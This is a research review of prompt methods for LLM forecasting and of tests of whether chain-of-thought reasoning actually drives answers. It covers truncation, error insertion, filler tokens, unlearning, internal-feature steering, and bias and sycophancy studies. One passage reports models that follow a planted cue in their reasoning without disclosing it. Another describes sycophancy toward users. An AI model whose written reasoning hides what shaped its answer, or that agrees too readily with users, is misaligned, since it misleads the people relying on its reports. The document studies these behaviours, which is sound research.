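In the main analysis, no prompt made the forecasts significantly better. The base-rate and frequency prompts helped a little in the simpler analysis. A forecast 46 percentage points away from the outcome scores 0.212, and an improvement of 0.011 would bring it about 1 point closer. The base-rate prompt also did no better than plain chain of thought. This supports the view that any request to reason would work as well, especially since the control prompt didn't include one.

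An even simpler explanation for the gains may be that the prompts lowered the models' forecasts. The average forecast was 45.3% with the control and between 42.7% and 43.5% with the frequency, base-rate and chain-of-thought prompts. Several of the sample questions are about dramatic events that did not happen, such as Ukraine regaining Crimea before the end of 2024. If most of the 100 questions resolved as "no", a prompt that made the models lean towards "no" would improve the score even if it did not help them tell likely events from unlikely ones.

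People seem to benefit somewhat more than models from similar techniques. In the Good Judgment Project, a research programme that ran large forecasting tournaments from 2011, about an hour of training in base rates and related techniques improved volunteers' Brier scores by roughly 10%. The base-rate prompt improved the models' scores by 0.011, or about 5% of their average. The comparison is loose, because the training combined several techniques and the volunteers forecast different questions.

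### Why the Bayesian prompt did harm

The Bayesian prompt changed the models' forecasts as well as their wording, and it made the forecasts less accurate. The forecasts were on average 13.4 percentage points away from 50% with the control and 19.9 points away with the Bayesian prompt, more than with any other prompt.

A little algebra shows what went wrong. Let s be +1 if the event happens and −1 if it does not. The Brier score of one forecast can then be split into three parts:

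(p − o)² = 0.25 + (p − 0.5)² − s × (p − 0.5)

The first part is the score for answering 50%. The second is a penalty for boldness, which grows as the forecast moves away from 50%. The third is a reward for moving toward the actual outcome, which becomes a further penalty if the forecast moves the other way. Bolder forecasts improve the score only if the reward grows by more than the penalty.

Schoenegger and colleagues report the mean and spread of the forecasts for each prompt, which is enough to estimate the boldness penalty. The change in reward follows from the change in Brier score. The estimates below use the simpler analysis to compare each prompt with the control. They are approximate because models sometimes refused to answer.

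| Prompt | Average distance from 50% | Change in boldness penalty | Change in reward for direction | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 17.2 points | +0.017 | +0.033 | −0.016 |
| Base rate first | 15.9 points | +0.012 | +0.028 | −0.016 |
| Bayesian reasoning | 19.9 points | +0.027 | +0.002 | +0.025 |
| Propose, evaluate, select | 17.5 points | +0.015 | −0.013 | +0.028 |

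Chain of thought also made the forecasts bolder, but it moved them in the right direction often enough to make up for that. The Bayesian prompt made them even bolder but hardly improved their direction, so nearly all of the harm came from unjustified confidence. The propose-evaluate-select prompt moved forecasts in the wrong direction overall.

The researchers suspect that the models imitated Bayesian updating. But updating also needs evidence, and the models had only the question and what they remembered from training. A model that must update without new information may treat details of the question as evidence or count the same fact twice. Suppose a forecaster starts at 50% and reads two reports, each of which would triple the odds of the event on its own. The odds become 9 to 1, or 90%, if the reports are independent, but only 3 to 1, or 75%, if the second repeats the first. Both calculations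 use Bayes' theorem correctly and differ only in whether the forecaster believes the reports are independent.

Schoenegger and colleagues did not check whether the written reasoning followed the prompts, so their study cannot show how often the models attempted a real update. It is still evidence against the claim that naming a method does not change the answer.

### Longer prompts and the first reasoning models

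Real forecasting systems use longer prompts, so Schoenegger and colleagues ran a second study on the same questions. They combined the prompts that had looked best and added others written by OpenAI's and Anthropic's automatic tools, and several from published research. They also added two reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini.

Combining methods did not make them more effective. One prompt combined base rates, reasons for and against, a premortem, alternative scenarios and a frequency out of 100. It improved the Brier score by 0.009, which was not significant and was no more than the base-rate prompt alone had improved it in the first study. Combining base rates with chain of thought made no difference. Schoenegger and colleagues say the effects on the reasoning models were largely the same as on the others.

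Only one prompt had a significant effect in the main analysis, and it made the score 0.023 worse. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments, wrote it. Its instructions are to give odds for the event, think of two or three related statements, give new odds assuming each statement is true, and then settle on a final figure. In the simpler analysis, the prompt made the score 0.016 worse, which was not significant after the correction.

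The researchers do not explain this result, but the prompt leaves out part of the calculation. If A is the event and B a related statement, then

P(A) = P(A | B) × P(B) + P(A | not B) × (1 − P(B))

The prompt asks for the odds of A if B is true, but not for the odds if B is false or for the probability of B. Suppose an event has a 20% chance, which would rise to 60% if some unlikely law passed. A skilled forecaster would give the law little weight, but a model that averaged the two figures would answer 40%. The average forecast with this prompt was 50%, while the models' averages across all the prompts were between 41.5% and 44.8%. One would expect this gap if the models gave too much weight to things that would make the event more likely. An experienced person may fill in steps that a written method omits, so a good method for superforecasters is not necessarily a good prompt.

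### Results from newer models

The models in those two studies are all old now, including o1, which was among the first reasoning models. More recent evidence also mostly suggests that rewording a forecasting prompt does little. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) reports that using a program to repeatedly alter and select prompts, in search of a better one, barely affected the model's performance.

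Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, tested methods on much stronger models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra. The models read the plans of economics studies and predicted the size of the effects without web access. Vivalt then compared the predictions with results that came out after the models' training data ended. The full set had 1,459 predictions from 36 papers, but the newest models could be tested only on the most recent papers. Vivalt compared the original prompt with two others, one based on reference classes (the groups of similar cases that base rates come from) and one based on scenarios. Across the models, neither produced more accurate predictions than the original prompt.

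The choice of model mattered more. On the papers released since May 2026, the average squared error fell from 0.030 with GPT-5.1 to 0.021 with Astra. The original prompt was also a more demanding baseline than Schoenegger and colleagues' control. It asked for a range of possible results as well as an average, and most of the models ran at one of their highest reasoning settings. A model that already reasons at length about uncertainty may benefit little from a reminder about similar cases.

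Methods can have a larger effect when they organise a longer process. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) built a system in which a model searches the web in up to ten steps. At each step, the model updates a record of its current probability, the evidence for and against, and the questions still open. Murphy calls this "Bayesian-style" because new evidence revises an earlier estimate, but the model chooses the new probability itself. The comparison system had the same tools and its full history, but no such record.

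On 200 questions from prediction markets and similar sites, the record improved Gemini 3.1 Pro's Brier score from about 0.045 to 0.025 and Gemini 3 Flash's from 0.044 to 0.028. GPT-5.4's score went from 0.038 to 0.041, a difference that could be due to chance. On another 200 questions, about whether figures such as share prices would rise, the record made little difference to any of the models.

The prompts for the market questions included the current market price, and always repeating that price would have scored about 0.034. Without the record, both Gemini models did worse than that. The record also made their forecasts vary much less between runs. The record may have helped partly by keeping the models from drifting away from a good starting point, which would be a real benefit but a narrower one than better reasoning about evidence.

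Murphy also tested what happens when a program does the updating by Bayes' theorem. For each search result, Gemini 3 Flash rated from 0 to 10 how typical the result would be if the event were going to happen, r₁, and if it were not, r₀. The program then adjusted the odds:

log odds after = log odds before + α × log[(r₁ + 0.5) ÷ (r₀ + 0.5)]

The number α reduces the weight of each result to allow for overlapping evidence. With ratings of 8 and 4 and an α of 0.35, a forecast of 50% rises to about 56%.

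This procedure follows Bayes' theorem in form, so the objection that the model only imitates the vocabulary does not apply. Yet it did worse than letting the model choose the probability. On 80 questions, the best version had a Brier score of about 0.117, compared with 0.088 for the model's own updates from the same evidence and 0.136 for leaving the starting probability unchanged. The explicit procedure did worse even though Murphy chose α to suit those same questions, which gave it an advantage. In the simplest version the best α was 0.05, so the program did best when it almost ignored the ratings. The theorem gives accurate results only when its inputs are accurate, and the model was better at judging the evidence as a whole than at rating each piece.

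*From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) reports a more favourable result for structured methods. Its system, AuditForecast, breaks a forecasting question into parts. On 90 prediction-market questions that resolved in May 2026, GPT-5.4 did better with this system than when it simply thought and searched. This held at low, medium and high reasoning effort. The gap was largest at low effort, where the simpler system became much worse and AuditForecast stayed fairly stable.

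At medium and high effort, the structured system also made substantially fewer web searches. Its queries may have been better and returned more useful facts. If so, the gain came partly from different evidence. That is still a benefit of the method, but a prompt cannot provide it when the model has nothing to search.

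## Whether the written steps produce the answer

Zhang and colleagues' strategy prompts changed the written reasoning much more than the accuracy. Researchers cannot tell from scores alone whether the new steps affected the answers, so they alter the reasoning and check whether the answer changes.

### Five ways to interfere

In the screening problem, 1% of women have cancer and the correct answer is 7.8%. Suppose a model writes that the starting probability is 1%, and a researcher changes this to 10% and lets the model continue. A model that puts the written figure into Bayes' theorem will now get

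(0.80 × 0.10) ÷ (0.80 × 0.10 + 0.096 × 0.90) = 0.08 ÷ 0.166 ≈ 48%

If the model still answers 7.8%, the altered step did not determine the answer. The model may have memorised the answer or used the correct figure from the question.

Changing a step in this way is one of five common tests. The table lists how each could help show whether a model carries out a named method.

| Test | What researchers do | Result in favour | Result against |
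|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Stop the reasoning early and demand an answer | The final answer appears only after the method's key step | The model already gives it before that step |
| Corruption | Insert an error into a step | The answer changes as the error implies | The answer stays the same |
| Paraphrase | Reword the steps but keep their content | Accuracy stays the same | Accuracy falls, so something in the wording mattered |
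| Filler | Replace the steps with dots or numbers | The gain from reasoning disappears | The gain remains |
| Unlearning | Train the model to lose a step's content | The answer changes | The answer stays the same |

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first four as a set. It used a model with 175 billion parameters and eight multiple-choice tasks. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two to get 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning, it calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67% instead of 7.2%, so in this case it clearly used the written step.

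Written reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Paraphrasing the reasoning made little difference to accuracy, and filler text did not improve it.

The reasoning could also change answers without improving them. The model's answers depended more on its reasoning for a set of logic questions than for any other task except algebra, yet reasoning raised accuracy on those questions by only 1 point. So a named method that leaves accuracy unchanged, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, may still have changed how the model reached its answers.

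### Reasoning that guides an answer but hides its source

A model may use its written steps to reach an answer and still leave out other things that influenced it. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) measured the two separately in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*. They recorded the probability a model gave to its final answer after each step. They also added misleading cues to the question, such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is X", and checked whether the written steps disclosed the model's use of them.

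The questions were mostly about common sense, law-school logic and science. Distilled models, which learn from reasoning written by a stronger model, changed their first answer after reasoning in 65% of cases, compared with 25% for ordinary chat models and 24% for full reasoning models. When the reasoning models changed their answer, they were more likely than the chat models to be correcting a mistake.

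Some distilled models moved step by step towards the professor's answer without mentioning the professor, so their reasoning influenced the answer but was unfaithful. Reasoning models sometimes did the opposite and credited the cue even though they had favoured its answer from the start. A forecast could likewise depend on a written base rate that the model chose to fit a number in the question. Changing the base rate would not reveal why the model chose it.

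*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful even when it leaves out a cue, and applies the unlearning test to cases that cue tests had classed as unfaithful.

### Why changing the text can mislead

In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) developed the unlearning test because removing a step from the text may not remove the information from the model. They trained the model to give the content words in each reasoning step a lower probability, one step at a time. Then they asked for an answer without written reasoning. If the answer changed, the model had probably been relying on that content. They also checked that the model still answered most other questions as before.

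Tutek and colleagues compared unlearning with inserting mistakes, using four small models and four sets of questions. Unlearning changed more answers in 12 of the 16 comparisons. For Llama 3 8B on a set of science questions, unlearning changed 39.6% of answers and inserted mistakes changed 16.2%. Tutek and colleagues regard the unlearning figure as a lower bound on faithfulness, because a model may have a second route to the same answer or the unlearning may not fully work.

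Unlearning works better on facts than on procedures, so the researchers avoided arithmetic. The test could remove a claim such as "most new restaurants close within five years", but removing the practice of starting from a base rate would be much harder. The test also covers only questions where the model gives the same answer with and without written reasoning, which excludes the questions where a method is most likely to have made a difference.

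Text edits can also err in the other direction. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) gave models chains of facts about invented names, so the models could not answer from memory. Each edit to a step implied a specific new answer, and Qwen3 4B gave that answer in 88.2% of cases. The researchers then left the text unchanged and replaced the model's internal activity at the step with activity from a run in which the step was different. The model then gave the predicted answer in 76.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% when they inserted the same activity at a random place.

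They conclude that text edits overstate how much a model relies on its steps. But replacing the internal activity for the original fact in the prompt worked only 83% of the time, so some of the gap may come from the limits of the technique. Their findings disagree with those of Tutek and colleagues because a model can recover an altered fact about the world from memory, but not an invented name.

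How much the answer depends on the written steps also varies with the difficulty of the task. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, inserted an error into reasoning that had led to a correct answer, deleted everything after the error and had the model continue from there. Gemma 2 9B then reached a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school-level math, 22.3% on exam questions from many subjects and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard. When only numerical errors were inserted, the rate was 3.9% on school math and 64.5% on multi-step arithmetic.

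Jia and Mu's results don't fully support their description of the steps on easy problems as decorative. A model that recovers from a wrong step may have read and rejected it, as a person does who reads "2 + 2 = 7" and carries on with 4. The researchers had another model judge whether each recovery was a correction or a silent bypass, and the share judged to be bypasses ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% depending on the judge's instructions. Harder problems also give a model more chances to fail for reasons unrelated to the inserted words, although those words did reappear more often in the continuations that went wrong.

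### Steps that come after the answer

Many named methods include a check near the end. In "consider the opposite", for example, the model needs an answer before it can argue against it. If that answer is already fixed by then, the check may make no difference.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut the reasoning of three models after every sentence and asked for an answer each time. Confidence usually jumped at a single sentence and then stayed high. The jump typically came after 13–23% of the reasoning for Gemma 4 26B and 43–68% for gpt-oss-20b. The text after it often contained expressions of doubt and rechecking, but these rarely changed the answer.

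The researchers then altered a fifth of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition math. The model's answer stayed the same in 95% of cases when the altered numbers came after the jump, and in 61% when they came before it. The comparison is not quite even, because the model still had all of its earlier, correct reasoning in the first case but only the altered part in the second.

Late steps may still be useful. A check that confirms a correct answer leaves it unchanged, but the same check might have caught a wrong one. Scalena and colleagues measured when the model reached the answer it eventually gave, so any check that overturned an answer would by definition come before that point.

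*CRoS* (2026) points out another weakness in truncation: it removes information as well as a step. In its experiments, models rewarded for depending on their reasoning by this measure wrote shorter, less informative reasoning that often did not state the answer. Models rewarded for sensitivity to inserted errors explored and corrected themselves less. A high score on either test therefore doesn't always mean better reasoning, and a method that encourages self-correction could score badly on the second test because the model fixes the inserted errors.

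### What filler can do in newer models

Lanham and colleagues' finding that filler text doesn't improve accuracy no longer holds for many models. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, had Claude Opus 4.5 answer competition math problems without writing any reasoning first. It got 45% right, and 51% with the numbers from 1 to 300 inserted between the problem and the answer. Repeating the problem five times improved accuracy by the same amount.

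In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models with similar filler. On multi-digit multiplication, Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 71.8% to 81.8%, while GLM-5's did not improve. GPT-5.5's rose from 98.5% to 100%, but the researchers could not control the start of its replies, which may have affected the result.

Models can work on a problem while processing filler. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) found that filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on systems of equations from 31% to 61%. The filler was only dots, but they could read intermediate values from the model's internal activity at those dots. Copying that activity from one problem to another often changed the second answer. Filler may also help in other ways, since in one of Baherwani and colleagues' tests it improved accuracy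 even when they prevented the model from using the question while processing the filler.

These results partly support the view that any instruction to think at length would work as well as a named method, since extra text can help regardless of its content. But the effect is usually small compared with that of real reasoning. Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of Greenblatt's problems when it could reason in words, so filler provided about 6 of the 45 percentage points that reasoning added. The content of the reasoning accounts for most of the rest, though this doesn't show whether a named method improves that content.

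### A feature that starts reasoning

In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) looked for what a chain-of-thought prompt activates inside models. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, only a few of which are active at a time.

They gave each model 1,000 school-level math problems, once with a request for a direct answer and once with a request to reason step by step. For each feature k, they compared its average activity μ as the model began its reply:

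Δzₖ = μₖ(step by step) − μₖ(direct)

The researchers took the features with the largest differences as candidates, increased each one's activity under the direct prompt, and kept those that reliably improved the answers. For both Llama models, a single feature was enough. The researchers increased it only at the first token of the reply and tested the effect on new problems. The table shows accuracy, with the average reply length in brackets.

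| Model | Direct | Direct, feature increased | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5% (17 tokens) | 73.3% (83 tokens) | 79.3% (234 tokens) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46.7% (12 tokens) | 88.8% (53 tokens) | 96.1% (268 tokens) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.2% (5 tokens) | 70.9% (101 tokens) | 92.7% (181 tokens) |

So one small change inside the model can replace most of the effect of a prompt. The models also wrote more with this change, so it does not make written steps unnecessary. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B's most likely first word changed from a number to "Let", a common way to begin an explanation.

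He and colleagues also suppressed 25 of these features in Qwen3 4B while it reasoned step by step. Its accuracy on the math problems fell from 61.1% to 12.1%, although its replies became slightly longer, so long text was clearly not enough to get the right answer. However, suppressing that many features throughout a reply could also damage the model in other ways. Suppressing 25 unrelated features would be a useful comparison to check for this.

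The next experiment is the most relevant to named methods. In Llama 3.1 8B, prompts to think carefully, explain the answer or solve the problem carefully all activated the same feature, some more strongly than the step-by-step prompt did. Accuracy was similar with all these prompts. He and colleagues then tried "pseudo-CoT", a prompt that told the model to restate the problem using words such as "First" and "Next" but not to calculate anything before answering. This prompt activated the feature even less than asking for a direct answer did.

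In pseudo-CoT, the model mirrors the wording of reasoning because it is asked to, and the result shows that the feature does not simply respond to that wording. It may respond to the prompt's explicit instruction not to calculate. The result also comes from one fairly small model and one type of problem.

The prompts produced similar accuracy, which fits the view that any request to reason works about as well as another. But none of them named a distinct method. The researchers had selected the feature because it separated reasoning from answering directly, so it would probably respond similarly to a Bayesian prompt and a premortem. The feature was also most active at the start of a reply and faded quickly. Among step-by-step replies, its activity had almost no correlation with whether the answer was right (−0.02). A method could still affect which steps follow once reasoning has begun. He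 and colleagues cite other research that used such features to control particular strategies, including backtracking, so researchers may be able to find features that distinguish between methods.

*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) compares three explanations for why reasoning helps: the written text, the internal states and the extra computation. It favours internal states as a working hypothesis, but does not treat this as settled for every task. If this is right, a method's wording matters mainly through the internal process it triggers, and two methods that read very differently could trigger much the same process.

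### Having the algorithm and still failing

A model may attempt a method but fail to carry it out. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested this with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Reasoning models solved small versions but failed completely on larger ones. Even when the prompt included the algorithm for solving the puzzle, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 failed at about the same number of discs as before.

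The models had the procedure, so what they lacked was reliable execution. A tiny error rate is enough to cause such a collapse. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, its chance of a perfect solution is

0.999^(2ⁿ − 1)

If a model has a 99.9% chance of getting each Tower of Hanoi move right, independently of the others, its chance of completing the shortest solution without an error is 88% for 7 discs, 36% for 10 and under 2% for 12. A better description of the algorithm would not help unless it also reduced the errors.

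Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the largest puzzles required more text than the models could write, and that models did well when they could instead write a program to print the moves. This objection is fair for the largest puzzles, but it does not explain failures at 10 discs, where 1,023 moves at about ten tokens each would have fitted easily within the limit.

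Later work showed that results depend heavily on how a model executes the procedure. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) gave the strategy to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without built-in reasoning, and had it make one move per call, choosing each move by a vote across repeated calls. The system solved the 20-disc puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. Ebouky and colleagues' cognitive tools also ran each operation as a separate call, and more reliable execution may explain some of their advantage over a single long prompt.

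### The missing experiment

None of these studies changes the steps a model writes when using a named method and compares the result with a matched control. The closest is *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), which cut short the written reasoning or inserted errors into it under several prompting methods. Models changed their answers most often after an inserted error when they were prompted to split the question into parts and answer each part in a separate call. This shows that a prompt can affect how much a model depends on its written steps, but separate calls also change what the model can see at each step.

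To test this with Bayes' theorem, a researcher could write screening problems with new percentages and give a model either a Bayesian prompt or general advice of the same length. The researcher would then change the base rate where it first appears in each reply and let the model continue. The exact answer that should follow can be calculated from the theorem, as with the 48% above. If the model gave that answer equally often under both prompts, it would probably be making the same calculation whether or not the prompt named the theorem. If it gave that answer more often under the Bayesian prompt, naming the method would have made the answer depend more on the base rate, even if accuracy stayed the same.

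Some control replies would not mention a base rate. The researcher should count these as not depending on one, because excluding them would compare the Bayesian prompt only with the most Bayesian control replies. Replacing the model's internal activity at the base rate, as Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane did with their invented names, would help with models that correct the altered figure.

No formula gives the right answer after a premortem, but we can predict how an edit to the premortem should affect the model's confidence in the plan. Deleting the most serious cause of failure should raise it, while deleting an unimportant sentence of the same length should not.

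## Whether debiasing prompts remove bias

Debiasing prompts are easier to test than most named methods because researchers can introduce the bias themselves. They add a cue to the question, such as a misleading number or someone else's opinion, and measure how far the answer moves. Then they check whether a debiasing instruction moves it back.

### Warnings and procedures for people

In 1984 the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested "consider the opposite" on supporters and opponents of the death penalty. Participants read two studies of whether it deters murder, one favouring each side. People tend to find the study that agrees with them more convincing, and telling participants to be objective and unbiased did not prevent this. Asking them whether they would have judged each study the same way if its results had been reversed prevented it. Warnings also fail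 to stop anchoring in people, as Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *CogBias*, a study of such errors in language models.

Doubting an answer can also improve accuracy more than just giving another one. The psychologists Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig had people answer factual questions, consider how they might be wrong, and answer again. *Could you be wrong* (Hills, 2025) reports that combining the two answers improved accuracy about ten times as much as when people just answered twice.

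Checklists mainly stop people from skipping steps. In a study published in 2009, deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% when eight hospitals introduced a surgical safety checklist. The researchers compared the hospitals only with their own earlier results, so other changes may have contributed.

### Measuring a bias and its correction

Huang and colleagues illustrate anchoring with a model that values an item at $120. When the prompt mentions that similar items sell for $800, the model answers $350. If $120 is the right answer, the bias is

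bias = answer with the cue − answer without it = $350 − $120 = $230

The table adds three invented warnings to this example.

| Prompt | Answer without the $800 | Answer with the $800 | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | $120 | $350 | +$230 |
| Warning that reduces the bias | $120 | $180 | +$60 |
| Warning that overcorrects | $120 | $60 | −$60 |
| Warning that lowers every answer | $80 | $120 | +$40 |

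The overcorrecting warning leaves the answer $60 too low, which is as bad as $60 too high. The warning that lowers every answer seems to work perfectly if a researcher only tests questions with the cue, because the model answers $120. But the $800 still raises the model's answer by $40, and the model now undervalues items when nobody has mentioned a price. The researcher has to test the warning without the cue as well to notice this.

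### One instruction and four families of bias

Huang and colleagues tested three models that are now old (GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B) on four families of bias, then added a short debiasing instruction to the prompts. The table shows the average change in score, in percentage points.

| Family | Example of a test | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement | Estimate a project's chance of success after reading about a competitor's | −4.4 |
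| Information processing | Choose the better of two replies, whichever comes first | −1.1 |
| Social | Recognise that a story does not reveal which of two people did something | +5.9 |
| Response | Answer an opinion question without favouring the first option | +40.5 |

Each figure is the score with the instruction minus the score without it, and in both cases the prompt contains the cue. The response tests differ in another way too. In the researchers' example, the prompt with the instruction also lists the options in a different order. Their score for this family is

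position independence = 1 − 2 × |p − 0.5|

where p is how often the model picks the first option. Suppose a model always answers that living standards will "get better", and this option comes first in the original question. Then p is 1 and the score is 0. If the researchers shuffle the three options at random, the same model picks the first option a third of the time and scores 0.67. The score has risen by 67 points although the model gives the same answer as before. Some of the 40.5 points may therefore come from the shuffling, and the study cannot show how much.

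In the social result, the correct answer to the ambiguous questions is that the text does not contain the answer, and the instruction is to answer "Unknown" if unsure. This instruction may reduce stereotyping, but it also gives the model a strong hint about the right answer.

For information processing, the instruction tells the model that the replies are in random order and that their position should not influence its judgement. This had almost no effect, even though it describes the bias exactly. Like Schoenegger and colleagues' anti-anchoring prompt, which did not significantly improve forecasts, it provides no step for removing the bias. A user who wants a verdict that does not depend on order could ask the question with the replies in both orders and discard any verdict that changes.

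The harm to judgement is harder to interpret because Huang and colleagues counted an answer as accurate if it matched the model's own answer to the question without the cue. An instruction that made the model more cautious about everything would lower this score even if the cue no longer influenced its answers. The researchers do not report how the instruction affected answers to questions without a cue.

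The average also combines very different results for 30 biases. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 24.3% on framing, where the same facts are presented as a gain or a loss. It fell from 82.4% to 62.8% on the disposition effect, the tendency to sell winning investments too early and keep losing ones too long. The cue had left most of the disposition-effect answers unchanged, so the instruction had little bias to remove and mostly changed answers that were already acceptable. Huang and colleagues suggest that such instructions may interfere with rules of thumb that were working.

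### What the probes and steering found

The researchers also looked for bias in the internal activity of Llama and Qwen. Their first probe distinguished biased prompts from debiased ones more than 99% of the time, even in the earliest layers, where a model has hardly begun to process meaning. They realised the probe was detecting whether the prompt contained a debiasing instruction.

Huang and colleagues then gave the model advice in both conditions. One version described a mental shortcut and encouraged the model to rely on it, while the other described the same shortcut and warned against it. The new probes were right 97.8% of the time on average. They conclude that the models represent the bias itself, but each version of the advice had fixed wording, so the probes could still have detected the wording instead. Tan and colleagues' probes for types of reasoning had the same weakness.

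Steering away from the supposed bias reduced the share of biased responses by 26–32%, but steering in random directions worked about as well. On judgement questions, for example, random steering lowered Llama's bias score by 0.111, compared with 0.121 for the direction the researchers had found. None of the eight comparisons showed a significant difference, which suggests that the steering worked mainly by disrupting the model.

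Steered models may give fewer biased answers because steering leaves them less able to answer meaningfully, and tests of their abilities support that explanation. In a preliminary test, a steering strength of 0.5 cut accuracy on ten very easy questions, such as the capital of France, from 100% to 6.7%. At a strength of 0.1, Llama lost less than one point on average across 25 benchmarks, but its bias score fell by only 0.05 to 0.09. The larger reductions in its bias needed strengths of 1.6 to 3.0.

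### Ignoring a cue or deleting it

Instead of asking the model to resist a cue, a prompt can ask it to remove the cue from the question. Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Debiasing Large Language Models for Decision-Making*, developed a procedure for this called self-adaptive cognitive debiasing:

- **Detect:** the model splits the prompt into sentences and judges whether each could bias the decision.
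- **Analyse:** if it finds any that could, it identifies the type of bias and gives its reasons.
- **Rewrite:** it rewrites the prompt to remove the bias while keeping the task.

The model repeats these steps until it finds no more bias, and only then answers the question.

Each question had two possible answers, and the researchers used three cues that all pointed to the wrong one. They told the model that 70% of the questions had that answer, that most people preferred it, or that mistakenly choosing the other answer would be severely punished while mistakenly choosing this one would not be punished. The questions came from finance, medicine and law. In the finance task, for example, the model classified statements from meetings of the US central bank's policy committee.

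The table averages their results over the three fields and four models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1. The first column of scores averages prompts containing one cue with those containing all three.

| Approach | Average accuracy | Accuracy with all three cues |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 50.3% | 21.5% |
| Answer, criticise the answer, revise it | 50.8% | 25.4% |
| Think step by step | 57.4% | 43.0% |
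| One-line warning | 58.3% | 34.5% |
| Rewrite the prompt once | 74.4% | 68.0% |
| Detect, analyse, rewrite | 86.9% | 87.0% |

The warning, "Be mindful of not being biased by cognitive bias," raised average accuracy in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and field. But it helped much less than rewriting and, when all three cues were present, less than thinking step by step. GPT-4o got all 100 medical questions wrong with the three cues, both with and without the warning.

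The researchers' examples show why rewriting works so much better. In one, the full procedure deletes all three cues and leaves only the task and the statement to classify. A single rewrite leaves in the sentence about what most people believe, and the model gives the wrong answer. The full procedure therefore works by removing the cues before the model answers, rather than by helping the model resist them.

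The named steps still help the model find what to delete. Without the analysis step, GPT-3.5 Turbo's average accuracy on the finance questions fell from 85.3% to 76.3%. With neither detection nor analysis, it was 62.1%. This is good evidence that a method can supply a better procedure, though the procedure edits the question and does not change how the model reasons about it. The steps also require several extra calls to the model.

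Lyu and colleagues did not report accuracy on the original questions without cues, so we don't know how close 86.9% is to that baseline. We also don't know whether the procedure would delete something important from a question that had no cues.

### When the cue is evidence

Deleting the cues helped because the researchers had made every cue misleading. Outside an experiment, a statement that 70% of the answers are B is a base rate, which is exactly what another named method tells the model to start from. Suppose the text of a question makes answer A twice as likely as B, and 70% of the answers really are B. The odds of A are then

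2 × (0.30 ÷ 0.70) ≈ 0.86

This gives A a probability of about 46%, so B is the better answer. A model that left out the base rate would choose A. Similarly, if only one kind of mistake has a severe penalty, it can be sensible to avoid that mistake even when it is somewhat less likely than the other.

CogBias has the same difficulty. The price of similar items is relevant to what an item is worth, so it may be reasonable to move an estimate some way from $120 towards $800. In one of the CogBias judgement tests, the cue is that a competitor recently succeeded with a similar product. A model that raises its estimate after reading this may be using evidence well, and a debiasing instruction that prevents this could make the estimate worse.

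Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, try to distinguish sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree too readily with the user, from a reasonable response to another person's opinion. They ask the model how likely an event is in three versions of a prompt. One contains no opinion, one includes an unnamed person's belief that the event will happen, and one attributes that belief to the user. Suppose the model answers 60%, 70% and 80%, in that order. The first 10-point increase could be a reasonable response. The second comes only from attributing the belief to the user, so it is better evidence of sycophancy.

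The researchers found clear signs of sycophancy across several models and three types of question. They also note that sycophancy can occasionally make an answer more accurate. If a model reacts too weakly to evidence, pressure from a user who happens to be right can push its answer closer to the correct probability. Removing the sycophancy then makes the answer less accurate, because the model still reacts too weakly to evidence.

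It therefore makes sense to delete a cue the user knows is irrelevant, such as a candidate's name when comparing exam scripts. When the cue might be informative, the user could ask with and without it and compare the answers.

### Psychological exercises as prompts

Stereotypes are harder to delete because the model has learned many of them in training, and they can affect an answer even if the prompt contains no biased statement. *Debias It Yourself* (Raj, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) adapts a programme by the psychologist Patricia Devine and colleagues that produced lasting reductions in people's implicit racial bias. It rewrites each of the programme's five exercises as a three-step instruction.

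| Exercise | Steps for the model |
|---|---|
| Stereotype replacement | Recognise the stereotype, explain why it may be wrong, replace it with a fairer statement |
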